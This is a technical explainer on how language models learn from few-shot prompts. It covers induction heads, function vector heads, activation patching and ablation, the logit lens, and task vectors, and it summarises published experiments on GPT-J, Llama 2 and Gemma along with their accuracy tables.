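# Function vector heads and concept-level induction in few-shot learning

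## Few-shot prompts, attention heads and causal interventions

In-context learning, or few-shot learning, is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Interpretability researchers have traced part of this ability to individual attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. Function vector heads produce outputs that encode which task the examples demonstrate. Induction heads find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and promote whatever followed it. Researchers first described induction heads that copy literal tokens (words or pieces of words). They have since described heads that do something similar with word meanings, relations between words, or abstract symbols.

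A few-shot prompt can be very short:

> hot → cold, big → small, fast →

A model that has inferred the rule continues with "slow". Each complete pair is a demonstration, and its output ("cold" or "small") is its label. The arrows and commas are separator tokens. The query is "fast", the input whose output the model must supply. At every position, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, so its answer to the query is its prediction at the final arrow.

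A few-shot prompt for antonyms doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer "give the opposite" from the example pairs. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) write such a prompt as [(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q], with N demonstrations and a query x_q. They collected more than 40 tasks, including giving antonyms, capitalizing a word, naming a country's capital and translating English into French.

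### The residual stream and what a head adds to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token position through a stack of layers. At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, for the last position of the prompt:

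h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}

The vector h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, m_ℓ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block (which processes each position separately), and a_{ℓj} is the output of the layer's j-th attention head. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits (one score per vocabulary token), which the model turns into probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads in a layer run independently and each adds its own vector to this sum. A researcher can therefore swap, average or delete one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 448 heads (28 layers of 16), and the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, has 5,120.

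What one head writes at position i is

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j as the head receives it. The attention weights A_ij determine which earlier positions the head draws on. The head computes them by matching a "query" vector at position i against a "key" vector at each position j (this query has nothing to do with the query of a few-shot prompt). The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head extracts from those positions and what it adds to the stream at i. Elhage and colleagues treat the two halves as separate circuits, QK for where a head attends and OV for what it writes.

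The separation matters because an attention map shows where a head attends but not what it writes. Two heads could both attend from the final arrow to "cold", with one raising the logit of "cold" and the other writing only that the word is an adjective. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads somewhat like the second in models slightly larger than the ones they analysed in detail. These heads carried a mixture of gender, number and tense over from nearby words.

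### Token induction heads

The best understood circuit for using context involves two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "The Dursleys" and, some sentences later, reaches "The Durs". The tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "leys", so the model has to predict "leys" next.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at the first "leys" now also encodes that the previous token was "urs". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "urs" forms a query that matches "urs" and compares it with keys that encode each position's previous token. The best match is the first "leys", because it follows the first "urs". The head attends to that position, and its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the logit of "leys". A standard transformer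 with a single attention layer cannot do this, because the second head needs the first one's output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the next one from statistics learned in training. "Token induction head" is now the more exact name, since there are other kinds. These heads also cause characteristic errors. For example, once a model has formed them, it gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" followed every earlier "Mrs".

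Olsson and colleagues then hypothesized more broadly that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. The scope of this hypothesis depends on what "in-context learning" means, and researchers measure two different things under that name.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries a model answers correctly after a given number of demonstrations. It means little without a baseline. Todd and colleagues took six tasks and kept only the queries GPT-J answered correctly with ten demonstrations. The model got 5.5% of these right with no demonstrations and 39.1% right when given demonstrations with shuffled labels. The shuffled labels helped, presumably because they still show the format and the kind of word that should come next.

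Token-loss difference is the older measure, and it does not require a task. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The measure is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th, so it captures how much better the model predicts with more context. Olsson and colleagues subtract in the other direction, which gives a negative score. A difference of 0.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, means the model gives the 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average.

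The 2022 hypothesis is about token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that this difference jumps from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads form during the same period. One-layer models show neither change, but the jump appeared in them when the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could implement an induction head. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference.

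The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models as medium and correlational. They also name a confound that is hard to dismiss: the window in training might be when a model first learns to chain layers together, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

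After the jump, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have about the same token-loss difference. Large models do predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, long before the 50th. The antonym prompt is only about ten tokens long, so a result about token-loss difference may not hold for few-shot accuracy. Later ablation studies found that the two can diverge.

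A head that only copies tokens cannot answer the antonym prompt, wherever it attends, because "slow" appears nowhere in the prompt. The last token before the answer is the arrow, which has occurred twice before, followed once by "cold" and once by "small". A token induction head promotes those two words, and both are wrong. A head that matched a longer sequence would need an earlier "fast →", which the prompt does not contain.

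This does not refute the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, which also covers approximate matching. They reported induction heads that also translate or match patterns loosely. Copying may also help a little, since Elhage and colleagues found that copying circuits raise the logits of similar tokens too, though by less. But similarity to "cold" and "small" favours "warm" and "large" at least as much as "slow". Some component has to detect that the pairs are opposites, and the model has to apply that relation to "fast".

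### Patching, ablation and the logit lens

The main tool for finding such a component is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment, which uses two prompts and three passes through the model. For the antonym task, the clean prompt could be the one above, and the corrupted prompt could be the same words with the labels swapped (hot → small, big → cold, fast →). The first pass runs the clean prompt and stores every head's output. The second runs the corrupted prompt and records the probability of "slow". The third repeats the corrupted run but replaces one head's output at the final arrow with the stored value. If "slow" becomes more probable, that head's output carries information that helps restore the answer.

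The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any that represent only that the answer should be a country. Exchanging labels is a good choice for antonyms because it changes the pairing but keeps the vocabulary and format the same.

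The result of patching also depends on its direction. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. If an output needs two heads, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one disrupts the output. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the output, but corrupting only one has no effect. Patching can therefore show that an activation has a causal effect on the difference between two prompts, but not that the list of components is complete or that the effect extends to other prompts.

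Ablation removes a component's contribution and needs only one prompt. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation and later layers may rely on what the head contributes on every input. An average over antonym prompts alone would preserve any signal for "antonym", because all those prompts share it, so removing the signal requires averaging over other text.

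A drop in performance after zero ablation proves that the model depended on the head's output, but the drop could come from lost information or from the disruption caused by an unusual activation. Mean ablation reduces that disruption, so it gives better evidence that prompt-specific information mattered. Even then, a small drop does not prove that the head contributed nothing, because other heads may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components replaced about 70% of an ablated component's contribution, which would make an important head look less than a third as important as it was.

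Every method of this kind also risks putting the model into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using an example where natural activations fill a disc. Combining the first coordinate of one point in the disc with the second coordinate of another can give a point √2 radii from the centre, outside the disc. They also measured such departures for three common intervention methods in real models. Many are harmless, because later layers ignore the directions involved. Others could activate pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive, even when the model still gives the expected answer. Swapping a head's whole output avoids mixing coordinates within that output, but the resulting sum in the residual stream may still be one that no real prompt produces.

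There is no general way yet to check whether an intervention succeeded for the right reason, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows beforehand which ones did. The practical remedy is to require several kinds of evidence together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts a claim about a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

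The logit lens involves no intervention. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skips all the remaining layers and applies the final normalization and unembedding directly:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

The result is a distribution over tokens, as though the model had stopped at layer ℓ. Researchers decode other internal vectors, including function vectors, in the same way. If "slow" ranks high at the final arrow halfway through the layers, the answer is already present there in a form the unembedding can decode.

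The logit lens is more reliable on some models than others. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it fails to give plausible predictions for several other model families. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model they tested, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Their alternative, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer and reduces both problems. The logit lens can show that a vector points towards certain output words, but not that the model uses the vector that way. Nor does an unreadable result show that the vector carries no information, since a vector that encoded "give the opposite" need not resemble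 any word.

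## Function vectors and the heads that carry them

If some heads encode the rule "give the opposite", their outputs on different antonym prompts should have something in common. Copying that common part into a prompt that lacks the rule should then make the right answer more likely. Todd and colleagues used this idea to search for such heads, examining only attention heads and only their outputs at the final token.

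### How to extract a function vector

The procedure starts with a set P_t of prompts for one task t. Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations, and included only prompts that the model answers correctly. For head j in layer ℓ, they averaged the output over these prompts:

ā^t_{ℓj} = (1/|P_t|) Σ_{p ∈ P_t} a_{ℓj}(p)

The demonstrations and queries differ from prompt to prompt, so most of what a head writes about particular words averages out. The average keeps whatever the prompts share, which includes the task but also the format and the kind of word that serves as an answer.

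The next step uses prompts that do not demonstrate the task. In a shuffled prompt p̃, the labels are still antonyms of something, but each one stands next to the wrong input. The researchers ran the model on p̃, replaced one head's output with its average ā^t_{ℓj}, and measured how much the probability of the right answer y_q rose. This rise is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE:

CIE(a_{ℓj} | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_{ℓj} := ā^t_{ℓj})[y_q] − f(p̃)[y_q]

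The term f(p̃)[y_q] is the probability of y_q after the shuffled prompt, and := marks the replacement. Averaging over 100 prompts with different queries keeps the patch from carrying the answer itself, except on tasks with only a few possible labels. A patch from a single correct run could carry the answer, because a head might write "slow".

Todd and colleagues repeated the measurement for every head on 25 shuffled prompts per task. They averaged the results within each task and then across the set of tasks T, which gives the head's average indirect effect, or AIE:

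AIE(a_{ℓj}) = (1/|T|) Σ_{t ∈ T} (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_{p̃ ∈ P̃_t} CIE(a_{ℓj} | p̃)

For GPT-J they used 18 tasks, all of which the model performs better with ten demonstrations than it would by always guessing the most common label. The heads with the highest AIE form a set A. These are the function vector heads, and the function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs:

v_t = Σ_{a_{ℓj} ∈ A} ā^t_{ℓj}

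The set A is the same for every task. The antonym vector and the English-French vector come from the same heads, and differ only because those heads produce different outputs on antonym and translation prompts.

In a made-up example, the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt "hot → small, big → cold, fast →". Replacing one head's output with its antonym average raises the probability to 0.18, so the CIE is 0.08. On another shuffled antonym prompt, the same replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.24, a CIE of 0.04. The head's average CIE for antonyms is therefore 0.06. If its average CIE for country-capital prompts is 0.02, and these are the only two tasks, its AIE is 0.04. Suppose this head and one other have the highest AIEs, and the residual stream has only three dimensions. If their average outputs on correct antonym prompts are (0.5,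 −1.0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), the antonym function vector is their sum, (0.8, −0.6, 0.3).

An AIE of 0.04 would be high in a real model. The strongest head in GPT-J has an AIE of about 0.053, and the strongest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 has one of about 0.037. No head restores the task by itself.

### The heads in GPT-J and larger models

Todd and colleagues chose ten heads for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks levels off at about that number, although some tasks benefit from more. Nine of the ten are in layers 8 to 15 of the model's 28, and the tenth is in layer 24. They attend from the final token mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations ("cold" and "small" in the antonym prompt). A token induction head would attend to the same places, but only some of the ten behave as induction heads on random repeated tokens.

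For larger models, the researchers increased the number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads, using 20 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 50 for the 13-billion version and for GPT-NeoX (an open model with 20 billion parameters), and 100 for the 70-billion Llama 2, or about 2 to 3% of the heads in each case. The cutoff is a practical choice rather than a natural boundary. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), which uses the same selection but extracts a vector from each prompt, also treats the number as something to settle by experiment.

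The selection of function vector heads does not depend much on using exactly ten demonstrations. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning for Robust Measure of LLM Prediction Confidence* (2026) varied the number from four to ten and found that the selected heads stayed consistent. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the function vectors from neighbouring numbers of demonstrations also became more similar in direction as the number grew.

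### What happens when the vector is added to a new prompt

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the final token of a new prompt, after some layer ℓ:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + v_t

The remaining layers then ran as usual. The prompt was either shuffled or zero-shot (a query with no demonstrations). An answer counted as correct if the model's most probable next token was the first token of the right answer. The main results come from adding the vector about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2). They are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

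| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

GPT-J can already produce antonyms, but its zero-shot baseline is low because a prompt that contains only the word "fast" doesn't indicate that the task is to give an antonym. The gain from adding the vector therefore measures how well the vector specifies the task. The vector works much better on shuffled prompts, which already show the format and the kind of answer, than on zero-shot ones.

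Selecting heads makes a large difference. Adding GPT-J's entire residual stream, averaged over the correct prompts, raised zero-shot accuracy only to 9.5%, while adding the function vector raised it to 57.5%.

Accuracy with the vector varied widely across the six averaged tasks, from 19.7% on past tenses to 83.2% on capitals in one set of zero-shot measurements on GPT-J. Todd and colleagues tested 34 further tasks, on which zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in the largest Llama 2. Many of these tasks, such as picking the first item from a list, were not used to choose the heads, so the heads are not specific to the tasks used to select them. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on finding synonyms, judging sentiment, naming an athlete's sport or lowercasing a first letter.

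All the percentages in the table are calculated only over queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations. The 57.5% is therefore the share of GPT-J's few-shot successes that the vector reproduces, not GPT-J's accuracy on the tasks. If a model solved 80% of a task's queries with ten demonstrations, and the vector reproduced 57.5% of those successes, the model would solve 46% of all queries with the vector, plus any it got right only with the vector.

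The filter is reasonable here because a vector can't be expected to transfer a task that the model can't do, but it could overstate how well the method works on hard tasks. Todd and colleagues therefore repeated the GPT-J experiment without the filter. Accuracy fell only slightly, on a few tasks, so the filter affects how to interpret the accuracy more than it affects the size of the effect.

The vector also works in other prompt templates and in ordinary sentences, though less evenly.

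### Why the effect disappears in late layers

The function vector works best when added in early and middle layers. Its effect drops sharply about two thirds of the way up, around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and after layer 48 of 80 in the 70-billion version. Adding the vector beyond that point does almost nothing.

A function vector works less well when inserted near the top of the model than at layer 9, so the layers in between must respond to it and produce most of its effect. If the vector worked by directly raising the logits of the right words, late insertion should work about as well as early insertion, because a vector added at either point reaches the unembedding unless a later layer cancels it. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers the task but doesn't carry it out. They contrast this with earlier reports of word-vector arithmetic in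 transformers, where the added vector works best in late layers.

This is good evidence that later computation is necessary, but it doesn't show what that computation is, because two different mechanisms would produce the same drop. Feed-forward layers might compute the antonym once they receive the instruction. Or middle-layer heads might move information about "fast" to the final token, and an instruction that arrives after they have run would be too late to affect what they move.

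GPT-J's function vector includes the output of a head in layer 24, but the experiment inserts the whole vector at layer 9, long before that output would normally appear. To check whether the effect was an artefact of this, Todd and colleagues added each head's average output at its own layer instead. On shuffled prompts, this worked as well as the single insertion for all six tasks. On zero-shot prompts, it matched the single insertion for most tasks, did worse on French and did better on past tenses. These results show that collecting the outputs at one layer doesn't create the effect.

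### Could the vector be only a list of likely words?

A simpler explanation is that v_t may just make a set of words more likely, such as capital cities for one task or plural nouns for another, without encoding anything like a function. The rest of the model, which has access to the query, would then select the word that fits best.

Decoding the vectors with the logit lens gives this reading some support. The country-capital vector decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", the plural vector to "cards", "stocks", "helmets", "items" and "phones", and the sentiment vector to "positive" and "negative". But the antonym vector's top tokens are "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but aren't a useful list of answers. The English-French vector decodes to fragments that make no sense, but it still causes GPT-J to translate.

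Todd and colleagues tested whether the tokens a function vector decodes to are enough to explain its effect. They optimized new vectors to decode to the same probabilities as the original over its 100 most probable tokens. They also made versions that matched the probabilities of all roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. The table gives zero-shot accuracy when each vector replaces the original.

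| Task | Function vector | Matches top 100 tokens | Matches all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country-capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English-French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present-past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular-plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On four tasks, the top 100 words have about the same effect as using no vector. For capitals they retain most of the vector's effect, and for plurals about half. So the word-list reading is partly right for tasks whose answers form a recognizable category, but it explains antonyms and translation poorly.

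The versions that match all tokens are harder to interpret. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so matching 50,000 probabilities exactly would almost determine the vector's direction. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that the decoded words themselves matter. Decoding also discards the vector's length, because the final normalization rescales it. A replacement could match every word and still be too weak or too strong to have the same effect as the original. This loss of length may partly explain why the all-token version for capitals does worse than the 100-token version, and it makes the failures of the 100-token versions slightly less conclusive.

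A more direct test measures which words the original vector promotes for a given query. For "South Africa", the country-capital vector raised the log-probability of "Pret" (the start of "Pretoria") by 4.7, "Johannes" by 4.2 and "Cape" by 3.9. It raised "London" by only 1.3 and "Paris" by 1.0, although both are among the top words in the vector itself. For "static", the antonym vector raised "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic" by about 4, while "counterpart" rose by 0.4 and "lesser" fell by 0.3. A fixed list of words would raise the same words for every query. These are only a few examples, but they fit the late-layer result, since something after the insertion has to combine the vector with the query.

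A related objection is that the vector could be a word-embedding offset. In many word-embedding spaces, adding one fixed vector to the embedding of a country's name gives a point near its capital. If v_t produced antonyms by the same simple addition, calling it a "function" would be an exaggeration.

Todd and colleagues have a short argument against this. Suppose a fixed offset v turned every word into its antonym. Then

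big + v = small and small + v = big

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v is zero and the two words are the same. No v works even if the result only has to land closer to the antonym than to the starting word, because v would have to point both from "big" towards "small" and from "small" towards "big".

The same reasoning applies to any cyclic task. For "next day of the week", adding the vector v seven times would have to return to the starting day, so 7v = 0. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for "next item" and "previous item" and found that both substantially raised zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J and in all three sizes of Llama 2. With the "next item" vector, GPT-J output "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". Without the vector, it repeated the query in these three cases.

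A single offset applied to word embeddings can't produce these answers, so the model must do something nonlinear with the vector. This doesn't prove that every function vector works this way. On a task like naming capitals, an offset or a word list might still explain much of the effect.

### Selecting heads by how far they depart from their usual output

Measuring the AIE takes a lot of compute. With 448 heads, 25 shuffled prompts and 18 tasks, GPT-J needs about 200,000 patched runs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) offers an alternative that needs less compute, based on the idea that a head doing something specific to the demonstrations should write something different from what it usually writes at the same kind of token.

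The usual output comes from a large sample of ordinary text. For a given head, let P_st be the average share of attention that a token of type s gives to tokens of type t. Let c_t be the average residual-stream vector of type t at that layer, and let v(c_t) be what the head would write if it attended to that average vector alone. The head's expected output at a token of type s is then

ẑ_s = Σ_t P_st v(c_t)

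This is a mean-field estimate, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average. The few-shot prompts in this study end in a colon, so the relevant expectation is the one for colons. The head's deviation on a task is its average output over the task's prompts, minus that expectation:

r^t_{ℓj} = ā^t_{ℓj} − ẑ_{ℓj}(colon)

Adler and colleagues rank heads by the length of this deviation and add up the deviations of the top ten to form the function vector. The method needs one run per few-shot prompt and a sample of ordinary text for the baseline, but no shuffled prompts or patching. For GPT-J, they estimated the baseline directly by averaging each head's output at 241 colons.

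They compared this with causal mediation on GPT-J and on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 208 heads. On GPT-J they first repeated the AIE measurement separately for three tasks and recovered seven or eight of the ten heads from 2023 each time. Their own method selected four to seven of the ten. Both sets of heads transferred the tasks about equally well, with accuracies of 84 to 86% on antonyms, 76 to 77% on capitals and 97 to 100% on past tenses, while ten random heads reached at most 1%.

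On Gemma, the two selections shared only two or three heads out of ten. The heads chosen by causal mediation were in layers 12 to 15, while those chosen by the mean-field method were mostly in layers 6 to 9. Adler and colleagues then tested both sets of heads with two kinds of vector: the raw sum of average outputs that Todd and colleagues used, and the sum of deviations. The table shows the share of 120 held-out zero-shot queries that Gemma answered correctly, with an average over the six tasks added at the bottom.

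| Task | Causal heads, raw sum | Causal heads, deviations | Mean-field heads, raw sum | Mean-field heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency of a country | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English-French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
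| Average | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Adler and colleagues describe their method as comparable to causal mediation, and the averages for the two complete methods (0.38 and 0.39) are consistent with that. But results on individual tasks differ greatly in both directions. The mean-field heads fail completely on capitals and currencies, and the causal heads with the raw sum fail completely on French. The best combination overall selects heads by causal mediation and computes the vector with the mean-field method.

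Subtracting the baseline probably helps because the new prompt also ends in a colon. The selected heads already write their usual output there, so adding the raw sum would duplicate it.

The scores also depend on how the vectors are added to the model. When Adler and colleagues scaled each head's vector up tenfold and added it at that head's own layer, the score for the causal heads with the raw sum rose from 0.07 to 0.53 on currencies, and the score for the mean-field heads with deviations rose from 0.01 to 0.19 on capitals. A failure in the table may therefore be due to the insertion method as much as to the heads. The two sets of heads compared much as before, except on the language task, where the mean-field heads overtook the causal heads.

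### What each selection can miss

Causal mediation works less well when the model can guess the answer from the shuffled prompt, because the right answer's probability is already high and heads have little room to raise it. In Gemma, the right answer's average probability on shuffled prompts was 0.35 for antonyms but 0.04 for translation. Adler and colleagues found that the ranking of heads was noisier where the answer was easier to guess.

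The shuffled prompts still contain capital cities as labels, so a head that encodes only "the answer is a capital city" produces much the same output on correct and shuffled prompts and gets a low AIE. The function vector can still contain that information, because it sums the selected heads' complete outputs, not just the part that differs between the two kinds of prompt. This would explain why the vector can decode to city names even though the AIE used to select the heads is largely insensitive to the answer category.

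The procedure patches one head at a time, so it gives low scores to heads that help only in combination. Restricting the measurement to the final token leaves out heads that act at earlier positions, such as the labels. Ranking heads by how much they raise the probability of the right answer excludes heads that lower it, which *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) identifies as a separate group. A head can also represent a relation the same way across prompt formats without having much causal effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds almost no overlap between such heads and the top 20 by AIE.

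The mean-field method has the opposite weakness, since it measures how unusual a head's output is and not whether it affects the answer. Few-shot prompts are unusual text because they repeat one format, list unconnected words and contain no sentences. A head that responds to any of these features will deviate strongly from its baseline, even if later layers don't use its output to produce the answer. A head that deviates only slightly, but in a direction that later layers depend on, will rank low. On capitals, ten strongly deviating heads transferred almost nothing, as one would expect if the top of the ranking was filled with heads irrelevant to the answer.

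Subtracting the baseline removes some of these heads. When Adler and colleagues instead ranked Gemma's heads by the size of their raw output, only five or six of the ten stayed the same, and transfer on capitals was zero. This only weakly supports the subtraction, because the mean-field heads also do poorly on capitals.

The Gemma results also show that a model's function vector heads are not a uniquely defined set, since two groups of heads that barely overlap can both induce the past tense in most held-out cases. The earlier group may pass information to the later one, or the model may have more than one way to represent the task. The transfer experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because they show only that a vector is sufficient to induce the task.

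Adler and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2 small, a much weaker model from 2019, for which the word-list reading is largely correct. With the vector for capitals, the model output a capital city for all 120 held-out countries, but only one was right. To see what the vector contained, they decoded the component from the best head with a variant of the logit lens that applies a separate matrix for each layer. In a vocabulary of about 50,000, capitals from the extraction prompts had a median rank of 9, held-out capitals 37, and capitals that appeared nowhere in the experiment 34. Unrelated words ranked around 21,000. The vector specifies the category of the answer, with a slight preference for answers from the prompts. Yet GPT-2 small gets 54% of these queries right with demonstrations, so the full prompt supplies something the vector lacks.

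## Task vectors in the residual stream

A function vector contains the outputs of only a few heads. A simpler approach is to take the model's whole residual stream at the final arrow. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) did this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, at about the same time as Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors. They found that this state, which they call a task vector, can often replace the demonstrations.

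### Splitting the computation into two stages

In learning theory, a learning algorithm picks one function out of a family. A linear classifier, for example, has the form h(x; θ) = θ · x, and training chooses θ. Hendel and colleagues propose that few-shot prompting works in a similar way. If T is the transformer, S the set of demonstrations and x the query, their claim is

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = 𝒜(S)

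The first stage, 𝒜, compresses the demonstrations into the task vector θ, independently of the query x. The second stage, f, computes the answer from x and θ alone. In this proposal, the first L layers at the final arrow carry out 𝒜 and the remaining layers carry out f.

An ordinary run of the model need not respect this division. Every layer at the final arrow can attend to both the demonstrations and the query, so the state after layer L could already contain the answer, and later layers could keep drawing on the demonstrations. The experiment blocks both routes:

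1. To extract θ, the researchers replace the real query with a dummy query. For the antonym task, the prompt could be "hot → cold, big → small, early →". They run the model on it and store the state of the final arrow after layer L.
2. To apply θ, they run the model on "fast →" alone, overwrite the arrow's state after layer L with θ, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The stored state can't contain an answer computed for "fast", because "fast" was not in the first prompt. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the real query and blocking attention to it, but this performed poorly.

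Overwriting the state helps show when information about the query has to reach the final token, which the function vector experiments left open. The overwrite replaces whatever the arrow had collected about "fast" by layer L with whatever it had collected about "early" in the dummy run. If the model still answers "slow", later layers must have retrieved "fast" from its own position. The experiment doesn't identify the components that then produce the opposite.

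Hendel and colleagues chose L by measuring accuracy on a development set at different layers. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the LLaMA models they tested, although the models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) reports a peak at about layer 15 in Llama-3-8B. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) writes the same search as ℓ* = argmax_ℓ acc_ℓ and repeats it for each task.

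### How much of few-shot accuracy the vector keeps

Hendel and colleagues tested seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters (three LLaMA models, three Pythia models and GPT-J) on 18 tasks with single-token answers. Across the models, the two-stage procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting, while accuracy with the query alone was 10 to 20%. The table shows some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, with the average over all 18 tasks at the bottom.

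| Task | Query alone | With task vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Country-capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present-past | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| French-English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| Average of 18 tasks | 15% | 79% | 87% |

Some losses were much larger than the average. In the smallest Pythia model, accuracy on English-Spanish fell from 76% with demonstrations to 26% with the vector. On "next letter", the vector did better than the demonstrations in several models (100% against 86% in GPT-J). The two-stage procedure therefore only approximates ordinary few-shot prompting.

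If θ represents the task, it should change little when the demonstrations or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues varied both to extract 50 vectors per task from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and found that vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy results, because prompts for the same task share a vocabulary, and vectors that encoded only "these words are countries and cities" would also cluster.

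Decoding the vectors with the logit lens gives mixed results, as it does for function vectors. In LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens for French-English translation include "English", "equivalent" and "translate", none of which appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the top tokens for the same task are mostly single letters and words like "in" and "the", but the vector still gives 68% accuracy.

### When the demonstrations and the vector conflict

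The accuracy results show that a task vector is enough to induce a task without demonstrations. When demonstrations are present, the model might not rely on such a vector, since later layers could still attend to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues tested whether it does by giving the model demonstrations of task A and patching in a vector for a different task B with the same kind of input.

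| Demonstrations (task A) | Patched vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no patch | Accuracy on B, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 96% | 95% |

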